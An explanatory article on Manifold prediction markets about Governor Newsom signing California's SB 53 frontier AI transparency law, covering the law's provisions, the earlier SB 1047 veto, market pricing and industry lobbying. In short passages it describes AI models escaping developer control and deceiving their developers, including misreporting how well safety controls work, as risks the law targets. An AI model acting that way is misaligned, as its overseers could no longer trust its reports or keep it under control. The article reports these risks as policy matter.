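# Manifold markets on Newsom signing SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law

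## What was SB 53, and what did the Manifold questions ask?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety practices of companies that build the most advanced AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed Wiener's stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047. It was the first American state law aimed specifically at such models. For most of September 2025, nobody outside the governor's office could be sure whether Newsom would sign the bill. Users bet on his decision on Manifold, a prediction site where people write questions about the future and trade on the answers, mostly with a play currency called mana (Ṁ). The current price of an answer serves as a forecast.

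### What the law requires

SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law and sets no safety standard that a model must meet. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that a company chooses its own methods for managing risk but must follow them once it has published them. Singer was a lead writer of the expert working group report that Newsom commissioned after the 2024 veto and that SB 53 draws on, so the article is well informed but not detached.

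The law applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which also had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. In October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models had crossed the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

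Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined narrowly as the risk that a frontier model materially contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways. The model might help someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or it might escape the control of its developer or user. The better reading is that the harm must come about in one of these ways. *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, instead lists the size of the harm and the three ways of causing it as four separate alternatives, which would make the law far broader because a model that escaped control and hurt nobody would qualify.

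A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework explaining how the company tests its models for catastrophic risk, what protections it applies, how it responds to dangerous incidents and how it guards its systems against intruders. The company must update the framework at least once a year and publish any change within thirty days, with a justification. The framework must also cover models used only by the company's own staff, including the risk that such a model evades internal oversight. The company must periodically send assessments of these internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

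The law also requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, covering basics such as intended uses and terms of service. Large developers must also include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain the role of outside evaluators. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that bear on security.

Summaries of SB 53 disagree about who must report incidents and how quickly. Singer and Phillips-Robins say large developers must notify the Office of Emergency Services immediately if lives are at risk. The Future of Privacy Forum says the duty applies to all frontier developers and gives them 24 hours in urgent cases. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), supports the second version. In that analysis, any frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical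 safety incident, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement or a similar authority when there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. An incident is reportable only if it involves actual injury or death, a catastrophe that has already happened, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks from retaliation if they report a substantial danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. The state attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks the rules for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue above $500 million, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue per violation.

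The law also sets up a consortium called CalCompute to develop a framework for a public computing cluster, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). This part of the law doesn't regulate anyone. The framework is a plan for shared computing power, and the cluster itself would have to come later.

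SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in *California governor signs Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a client note from the law firm Davis Polk. On 11 December 2025, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot itself undo a state law, which would take a court or Congress. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, asked its users in *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) whether a court would stop California from enforcing any part of SB 53.

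### The governor's options

A California governor can sign a bill, veto it, or do nothing, in which case it becomes law without a signature once the deadline passes. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers the state government, notes that this doesn't happen very often. The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. SB 53 had that much support on final passage, with 59 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 29 of 40 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). But overrides are also rare, so a trader could reasonably treat Newsom's decision as final.

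The final vote came on 13 September 2025, and the bill reached Newsom's desk on 23 September. Sources disagree about his deadline to act on it. Akin Gump's *California Governor Newsom Faces Deadline for Privacy and AI Bills* (2025) and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* gave 12 October, while Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Weighs Novel AI Bills vs. Tech Economy* (2025) gave 13 October. The dates probably differ because Akin Gump, a law firm, was writing on 8 September, when the Legislature still expected to finish on the 12th. The Legislature finished a day late, which extended the governor's deadline by a day.

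Official records fit a deadline of 13 October. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 10.13.25* (2025) announced a long list of new signatures that day, including one on AB 82, a bill on the privacy of health data. Manifold's *Gavin Newsom signs these 5 trans rights bills?* covered AB 82 and four other bills, and its listed closing date was 12 October, a day before the announcement. The confusion over the date made no difference for SB 53, which Newsom signed with two weeks to spare.

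A forecaster with no inside knowledge would probably start from the base rate, meaning how often Newsom vetoes bills that reach him. He vetoed less than 8% in 2021. In 2023 he vetoed 15% by CalMatters' count (156 vetoed, 890 signed), and the 2022 rate was similar. In 2024 he vetoed nearly 16% of all 1,200 bills, and about 18% of the nearly 1,000 that passed in the final days of the session. SB 53 also passed in the final days of a session, so 18% is the closest match, which implies a roughly 82% chance that the bill would become law.

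An informed trader could reasonably have put SB 53's chances somewhat below 82%. Most of a thousand bills attract little interest outside Sacramento, and nobody lobbies the governor to stop them. CalMatters lists controversy and opposition from powerful interests among Newsom's usual reasons for a veto, along with cost and bad policy. SB 53 had powerful opponents, and Newsom had already vetoed its predecessor.

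### How to read a Manifold price

Traders on Manifold buy shares in an answer. On a price scale from 0 to 100, a YES share pays 100 if the answer is YES and nothing if it is NO. At one point during trading, the price on Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* was 52. Someone who bought a YES share at that price would gain 48 if the answer was YES and lose 52 if it was NO.

If the buyer believes YES has probability p, the expected profit on the share is 48p − 52(1 − p) = 100p − 52, which is positive only if p is above 0.52. Anyone who thinks YES is more likely than 52% has a reason to buy it, which pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it is less likely has a reason to buy NO, which pushes the price down. The price settles where these pressures balance, which is why people read a price of 52 as a 52% chance.

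This question had 13 traders when its price was 52, and 17 traders by the time it closed. It was a thin market, meaning it had so few traders that the price may reflect little information. Manifold gives every new user Ṁ1,000 to trade with, and a single user with a firm opinion and a modest balance could have moved the price a long way.

The Brier score is the usual way to grade a forecast once the answer is known. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where YES counts as 1 and NO as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 52% scores (1 − 0.52)² = 0.2304 if the answer is YES and 0.2704 if it is NO. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for a forecast made with no information. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is YES and 0.81 if it is NO, so a confident forecast scores much better than the baseline when it is right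 and much worse when it is wrong.

Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report what they believe. Someone who believes p but announces f expects a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f equals p, so neither exaggerating nor hedging improves the expected score. A score on one question is still weak evidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% will score 0.81 one time in ten.

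### What the questions asked

The best-documented Manifold question on the 2025 decision, quoted above at 52, is *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, which does not mention SB 53. It would resolve YES if the state passed any new legislation focused on AI safety or AI regulation that year, subject to three conditions. Both chambers had to pass the bill, the governor had to sign it, and it had to be primarily about AI safety, with AI labs, compute governance and evals (tests of what a model can do) as examples. The user who writes a Manifold question usually also resolves it, which means closing it with an answer so that winning shares pay out. Manifold itself resolved this one YES on 4 October, five days after Newsom signed SB 53.

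The question's price is a slightly imperfect measure of Newsom's intentions. Until 13 September, it also reflected the chance that the Legislature would never pass a suitable bill, so early and late prices forecast different things. Newsom also had other AI bills to consider, including SB 243, which requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is not human and to have a protocol for suicidal users. If he had vetoed SB 53 and signed SB 243, YES holders could have argued that the question should resolve in their favor, though the examples in the rules made that argument fairly weak. This possibility would make the price slightly too high as a forecast for SB 53.

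The signature requirement works in the other direction, because the question would have failed its second condition if Newsom had let SB 53 become law unsigned. A question about whether SB 53 would "become law" would then have resolved YES. In 2024, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* listed signing, vetoing and letting the deadline pass as separate answers, and traders at one point put 6% on the last. At those odds, a question about SB 1047 becoming law should have traded six percentage points above one about Newsom signing it. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* was the first kind of question, so an unsigned law would have counted.

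A question's title is a poor guide to whether the governor must sign the bill or it only has to become law. The Manifold question on the five trans rights bills has "signs" in its title, but under its rules a bill that became law unsigned counted towards YES. Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?*, about New York's counterpart to SB 53, had rules that required the governor's signature by the end of 2025, so becoming law unsigned would not have been enough.

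Even careful rules leave room for judgment, because bills change before they are signed. The SB 1047 question excluded a version so weakened that it did essentially nothing. For Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*, the creator had said that a weakened bill would count but a fundamentally different one would not, and ruled in December 2025 that a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 would not count. New York's governor then signed a version much closer to SB 53 than the original had been. The creator sold their own position to have no stake in the answer, and later gave both texts and the rules to two AI models, Claude and ChatGPT. Both models produced the same answer, that the bill had become law, and the creator resolved the question that way.

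The Manifold question with SB 53 in its title, *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?*, asks whether Congress will override the law's main provisions, taking Newsom's signature on 29 September 2025 as given. Executive orders, such as the one Trump signed that December, do not count. The market is very thin, with one trader and Ṁ50 of bets, and has shown a price of 50%.

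## Why did Newsom veto SB 1047, and did Manifold see it coming?

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. SB 53 kept the computing threshold but demands much less of developers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, before training a model under SB 1047, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a model covered by the bill.

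SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue a developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing, and up to 30% for repeat offenses. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), this liability and the shutdown requirement both covered models under the developer's direct control.

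SB 1047 would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and set auditing standards. Wiener had already dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury after advice from industry, according to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The amended bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, a threshold SB 53 reached a year later.

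The bill split the technology industry. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. In a letter of 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), business groups told Newsom that the bill demanded unrealistic guarantees and would make developers liable even if they were not at fault. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker from San Francisco, also opposed it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers.

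### Newsom's reasons and the replies

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill regulated models based on the cost and computing power of their training, regardless of their actual risk. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law that covered only the largest could give the public a "false sense of security".

Hardly anyone on the bill's side believed Newsom's explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, argued in the newsletter thezvi that a lower threshold would have made a veto more likely, since Newsom had recently voiced concern about the bill's effect on small developers. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account draws on anonymous supporters, opponents had demanded guarantees for small companies and the bill's backers had gladly given them. The computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *Sad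 times for AI safety* that nobody on either side took the explanation seriously, though Mowshowitz found one exception, the policy writer Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill and thought at least some of Newsom's words were sincere.

Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Mowshowitz answered that the bill set conditions for releasing a model, not for particular functions. Once a general model is public, people will use it for whatever it can do, and a developer who publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't control how they use it. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of terrorists adapting a model that Meta has released. A rule about end uses would apply only to the terrorists,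 who would ignore it. This is a good reply about catastrophic misuse, and the bill was about catastrophes, but it doesn't address the more ordinary harms Newsom seems to have had in mind, such as a bad decision by a system that handles sensitive data.

Newsom's remaining demand was that a California law rest on "empirical evidence and science" and keep pace with the technology. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked such evidence "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. That is a weak answer, because the researchers' standing isn't evidence about the risk. His stronger argument was that the governor's office could have raised these points while there was still time to amend the bill. Newsom also did not address SB 1047's provision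 for keeping pace, which would have let the Board change by regulation which models the bill covered.

The veto message mentions the cost to innovation in only a few phrases, but many observers thought it was the deciding factor, either because Newsom believed the industry's warnings or because he needed its support. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that fought the bill, had hired Newsom's confidant Jason Kinney as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Ron Conway, an investor who reportedly lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election. These ties show that opponents had access to Newsom, but not what persuaded him, and he could have found the bill excessive without any lobbying. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball called the veto wise because the bill attempted too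 much at once, and noted that its requirement for data centers to vet their customers had received almost no public discussion.

Mowshowitz used share prices to test the economic argument. If SB 1047 had threatened the AI industry, Nvidia's shares should have risen when a veto became much more likely on 17 September, or when the market opened after the veto. They barely moved on either day. This is evidence against a large effect on the industry as a whole, but it is weak evidence about startups, which have no share price.

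### How Manifold priced the decision

After the Legislature passed SB 1047, traders at first put the chance of a veto near 50%. In an online discussion, one participant asked three of the largest holders of NO shares on Manifold why the chance was that high when the base rate was about 15%. To move from 15% (odds of about 0.18 to 1) to 50% (odds of 1 to 1), traders needed evidence between five and six times as likely to appear before a veto as before a signature.

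One trader thought the evidence was stronger still and put the chance of a veto at about 80%. The trader argued that Newsom had little to gain by signing and would not want to anger big technology companies or Pelosi. Pelosi's opposition seemed especially telling because a former speaker rarely attacks a state bill, let alone one by a fellow California Democrat. The questioner asked why the same pressure hadn't stopped state legislators. The trader replied that Newsom cared more about national figures because he wanted to be president, and that he would carry the blame alone. Legislators, the trader added, may have resented Pelosi's interference.

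Participants also discussed whether the bill had really been uncontroversial among California politicians. One pointed out that seven Democrats had voted no and that many members had not voted, which can be a polite way to vote no. This participant guessed, without having checked, that few bills on Newsom's desk had met as much resistance from Democrats. The final Assembly tally is consistent with that guess, since it shows neither a yes nor a no for 16 of the 80 seats.

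Another trader agreed with the case for a veto but put the probability at only about 60%, and said their Manifold position was largely an emotional hedge. Someone who hopes a bill will become law can buy NO shares so that a veto at least earns them some mana. Without this motive, the trader would still have bet on a veto, but much less. Hedging pushes a price further than the buyer's own forecast justifies, though in this case it pushed the price toward the correct outcome, a veto.

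On 17 September, Newsom appeared with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff at the company's Dreamforce conference. Fortune (2024) quotes him on the bill's "outsized impact" and on "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", meaning developers who publish models for others to use and modify. According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), he was weighing which AI risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and he described some of the other AI bills before him as "more surgical".

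On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the chance that SB 1047 would become law fell from 46% to 20% that day. The odds of a veto thus rose from 54:46 to 80:20, so traders treated his remarks as about 3.4 times as likely to come from a governor who would veto the bill as from one who would sign it. That was a reasonable reading of ambiguous remarks. Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that at the same event Newsom also spoke of "a deep sense of responsibility" to address some of the more extreme concerns about AI. A week later, Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) still described the outcome as unclear.

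Manifold's prices were close to Polymarket's. Around 20 September, Manifold's three-way question, which had 35 traders, stood at 77% for a veto, 17% for a signature and 6% for law without a signature, which put the bill's chance of becoming law at 23%. Mowshowitz's larger question, on whether the bill would become law, stood at 26%, and a separate question on a veto stood at 75%. These prices agree well but are not independent, because when two questions on the same event drift apart, traders can profit by betting on the cheaper side of each, which brings the prices back together.

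Mowshowitz's question resolved NO on 29 September, the day of the veto, so Manifold had favored the right outcome by about three to one since shortly after Dreamforce. Before Dreamforce, its odds had been close to even. Ball wrote that a veto was obvious to anyone paying attention after the "chilling effect" remark, and that the prediction markets had been "low-iq throughout", perhaps for lack of trading. Mowshowitz asked why, in that case, nobody had taken the free money. On Polymarket, a NO share cost about 80 cents after the remark and paid a dollar within two weeks, a return of 25%. Polymarket's question also had a fair amount of trading, with 519 traders and $554,000 in volume according to Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill?* Some of those traders presumably followed the story as closely as Ball did and still weren't sure.

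Commenters on Mowshowitz's Manifold question soon argued about what the veto message meant for the next bill. JBar thought Newsom was asking for a stronger law. WilliamKiely pointed to the passage on basic functions and high-risk settings, where Newsom asks for a narrower one. The two eventually agreed that Newsom wanted more regulation in one respect and less in another. A third commenter expected the next bill to be vetoed too, with "some other trick" to placate its supporters.

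### What the veto set in motion

Newsom had given some reason to think he might sign a later safety bill. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a state law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He also signed 17 other AI bills that session. The law firm Linklaters concluded that a revised safety bill could well reach his desk and have a different outcome.

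On the day of the veto, Newsom named three experts to help develop guardrails for AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The choice of Li alarmed some of SB 1047's supporters because she had publicly opposed the bill and had founded a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. The three later led the working group whose report came out in June 2025.

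The report was friendlier to regulation than those supporters had feared. It recommended that developers disclose their models' risks and what they do about them, and compared the issue to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. It also called for incident reporting that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The working group warned that capable models might learn to deceive their overseers, so it considered oversight inside the company important as well. It rejected any single threshold for deciding which models to cover, but pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which uses computing power as a default test and lets regulators consider other criteria.

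Wiener based SB 53 on these recommendations. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called the bill "watered-down", and a comparison with SB 1047 supports that description.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Newsom's position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties if company revenue exceeds $500 million | Size is the wrong test: not met |
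| Use of the model | Same duties whatever the use | Same duties whatever the use | The law should consider high-risk uses: not met |
| Safety standards | Required safeguards, shutdown capability, ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Company publishes and follows its own framework | Standards are too stringent: met |
| Evidence | Risk assessments, audits, redacted public records | Public reports, incident reports to the state, design based on the working group's advice | Law must rest on evidence: largely met |
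| Updating | Board changes the scope by regulation | State technology department advises yearly from 2027; Legislature decides | Law must keep pace: partly met |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation | Bad actors should face severe consequences: weaker than SB 1047 |

SB 53 also left out SB 1047's duties on companies that rent out computing power. Some other differences came from amendments in early September 2025. Before then, SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, allowed penalties of up to $10 million and let the attorney general adjust its scope, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

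The objection Newsom listed first in his veto message was among those SB 53 addressed least. Like SB 1047, SB 53 did not cover small, specialized models. Traders who took the veto message literally therefore had reason to expect a second veto in 2025, but those who thought he had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because of its burden on industry could see that Wiener had removed most of that burden.

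## What did the AI labs and the tech industry want Newsom to do?

Among the leading AI companies, only Anthropic took a formal position on SB 53, and it wanted Newsom to sign. OpenAI asked him for a way around California's rules but did not mention the bill. Most of the open opposition came from trade associations and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### The AI companies

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, five days before the Legislature's final vote. It argued that the bill would require practices that Anthropic and several competitors already followed voluntarily, such as publishing safety policies, and that without a legal requirement, companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but said that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. It also had a commercial reason to support the bill, which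 would make its rivals spend money on disclosure as it already did.

Anthropic would have accepted a stronger law. It wanted developers to describe their tests in more detail and regulators to have the power to update the rules. Amendments three days earlier had weakened the bill on both points.

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on 11 August (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). He asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a parallel set of rules, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already agreed to work with a federal center on testing its models. Lehane argued that a state can't do some safety tests, such as those that require sensitive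 information and national security expertise. He also wanted California to exempt smaller developers.

Transformer pointed out that the EU code requires companies to write safety frameworks but not to publish them in full. OpenAI's proposal would therefore have let a company that signed the code skip much of the public disclosure that was the main purpose of SB 53. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that OpenAI just wanted fewer bills. He doubted that it cared about consistent rules, because it had never set out principles for federal regulation.

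The final bill included a much narrower version of OpenAI's idea. The state's Office of Emergency Services may accept federal rules in place of California's, but those rules must be at least as strict as SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Signing the EU code would not be enough to comply. The committee thought accepting federal rules might lead to a national standard for incident reporting.

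Sources disagree on whether OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 53. Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* calls Meta and OpenAI two of the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) reports that Wiener wrote to all three companies in July 2025 asking for their input, and that most industry executives stayed neutral.

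The committee's July and September lists of supporters and opponents include none of the three companies, which supports Project Liberty's account of their formal positions. Industry Insider's evidence against OpenAI is a letter to Newsom, apparently the one from August, which doesn't name the bill. The article also describes SB 53 as covering models that cost over $100 million, a threshold from SB 1047.

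Transformer reported that tech companies were still quietly pushing back against the bill, mostly in Wiener's office and seldom in public, so calling them neutral is too generous. They complained about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Some of the large AI companies also belonged to trade associations that fought the bill, so they could benefit from the opposition without putting their names to it. OpenAI is best described as lobbying for an exemption. Meta took no formal position but was funding a campaign against AI regulation in general, and Google said nothing publicly.

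### Andreessen Horowitz and the trade groups

Andreessen Horowitz mainly objected to states regulating AI development at all. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the biggest danger of SB 53 was the precedent, which could lead to "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups could not afford to follow.

The firm also had a constitutional argument, which Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) published on 2 September in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states. Courts have inferred that a state may not burden that commerce too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Under a test from 1970, a court can strike down a state law if its burden is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits.

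The main obstacle to this argument is a 2023 Supreme Court ruling that upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. The Court reasoned that farmers could change how they raised all their pigs, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that AI developers often have none of these options. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't keep it out of one state, write a safety report that covers only Californian risks, or pass on its costs by raising the price of a free product.

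Their examples are New York's RAISE Act, a Colorado law and another California bill, AB 1018. Part of the argument also applies to SB 53, which makes companies disclose work done in other states too. But much of it depends on the cost to small companies, and SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

By September, five trade groups opposed SB 53 outright, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the only two that had opposed it outright in July. Another four, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it. That position amounts to opposition once the text is final. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress later asked Newsom to veto the bill, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To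 Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

The objection most likely to sway Newsom was that SB 53 used a company's size as a measure of risk. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet wrote jointly that small companies can build dangerous models too, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Newsom had made a similar argument about SB 1047, and his working group had warned against thresholds based on the developer instead of the model.

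But the industry disagreed about whether the bill should cover small developers. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz wanted to protect them from regulation, while the Chamber's coalition complained that the bill left them out. Wiener chose to spare small companies.

### What changed in the bill, and who had asked for it

Most of the important changes came in the amendments of 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that they were meant to address the opposition's concerns. Its earlier analysis, *SB 53* (2025) of 16 July, quotes the trade groups' requests at length, so readers can check which groups got what they asked for.

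| Provision | Before the amendments | After | Whose objection it met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Unclear: the trade groups' July letter predates the audit proposal |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | $100 million | $500 million | Those worried about smaller companies, including OpenAI; the Chamber's coalition disliked any size test |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Trade groups, which still found it excessive |
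| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No | Went further than the Chamber's coalition had asked: it objected to defining contractors as employees, but suggested another way to cover them |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state | Trade groups worried about security and trade secrets |
| Changes to the bill's scope | Attorney general could make them | Legislature decides, with yearly advice | The Chamber's coalition, which had criticized the attorney general's power |

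The coalition won smaller points as well. It had asked that companies be allowed to rely on the model cards (public descriptions of a model) that many already published, and the final bill allows this. It had also wanted a ban on false statements to cover only intentional or reckless ones. The amended bill exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

At least one change made the bill stricter. In the July version, a risk counted as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the September version lowered the threshold to 50.

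Removing the audits weakened enforcement the most. The committee had added them in July because the working group recommended outside assessments. Transformer wrote that without them, the state would depend largely on employees to reveal that a company had broken its own safety rules. Removing contractors from the whistleblower protections also made violations harder to discover, because outside testers who found a problem would no longer be covered.

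The trade groups thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but stayed opposed. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. They also wanted the bill to make clear that developers aren't responsible for their models after someone else substantially modifies them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said some opponents were "just never going to be happy".

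Newsom's office may have asked for some of the changes itself. After the signing, Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. A governor who helps shape a bill is much more likely to sign it, so Wiener's remark would have helped traders if he had made it earlier.

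In 2024, Google, Meta and OpenAI all publicly opposed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and the California Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that it "missed the mark entirely". A forecaster could reasonably conclude that Newsom would lose less industry support by signing SB 53 than he would have by signing SB 1047.

### Lobbying and political money

The industry kept spending despite its quieter tone. Politico reported in August 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties over the past year. Two new super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, also appeared that month. Meta launched one, Meta California, to back state candidates who favored light regulation of AI. *New Meta PAC backs candidates opposing strict AI rules* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that Brian Rice, a Meta policy vice president, would lead it. Andreessen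 Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed the other, Leading the Future.

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs to support friendly politicians, according to a New York Times report cited in *California’s newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted*. That figure doesn't measure spending against SB 53. Newsom could not run for governor again, so the super PACs had no direct leverage over him in a state race.

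Tech money could still influence him in other ways. According to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, Newsom was widely expected to run for president in 2028, and investors such as Ron Conway were reportedly funding his campaign to redraw California's congressional districts. Jim Steyer, founder of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that supported the bill, told the Sacramento Bee that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry". Tech money was probably the best reason to expect a veto, since its influence didn't depend on what the bill said.

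Relations between OpenAI and the bill's supporters were also hostile. OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin and other critics, whom it reportedly suspected of belonging to a conspiracy funded by billionaires. The subpoenas came during OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk, so they are weak evidence about its position on SB 53.

### The case for signing

Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. Labor unions and the University of California also supported it. While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Senator Scott Wiener issued a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Russell added that the companies' own leaders agreed that AI might cause catastrophes in the near future.

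Supporters argued that SB 53 would give the public information that no other law did. The EU requires companies to disclose their safety plans to a government agency, but SB 53 would make them publish a less detailed version. The bill would also be the first law anywhere to require reports of models dangerously deceiving their developers, for example by giving false information about how well safety controls work. Several startup founders endorsed the bill, which made it harder for opponents to claim to speak for startups.

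Perault and Ramaswamy argue that the paperwork required by laws of this kind doesn't make AI safer. A malicious developer could complete every required document and still release a harmful model, and an honest one might neglect ordinary safety problems to write about unlikely catastrophes. This criticism is partly right about SB 53, because a developer can write itself a weak framework, comply with the law, and still offer the public little protection.

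Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, was milder about its successor, SB 53. He doubted that disclosures about biological risks would make the average American trust AI companies more, but said the bill could still be worth doing.

### After the signing

Meta called the law "a positive step" toward balanced regulation. OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government", which fits the law's provision on accepting federal rules. KQED took Meta's statement as a sign that other developers had come to support Wiener's effort. The statement is weak evidence of support, because a company has good reason to be polite about a law it can no longer stop. Lima-Strong, citing Politico, noted that neither Meta nor OpenAI had openly championed the bill.

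McCune acknowledged that the law took some account of startups' needs, but said it was wrong to regulate how companies develop AI. He also said talks in Congress about a federal standard were encouraging. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praised the law while repeating that federal standards were essential. In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

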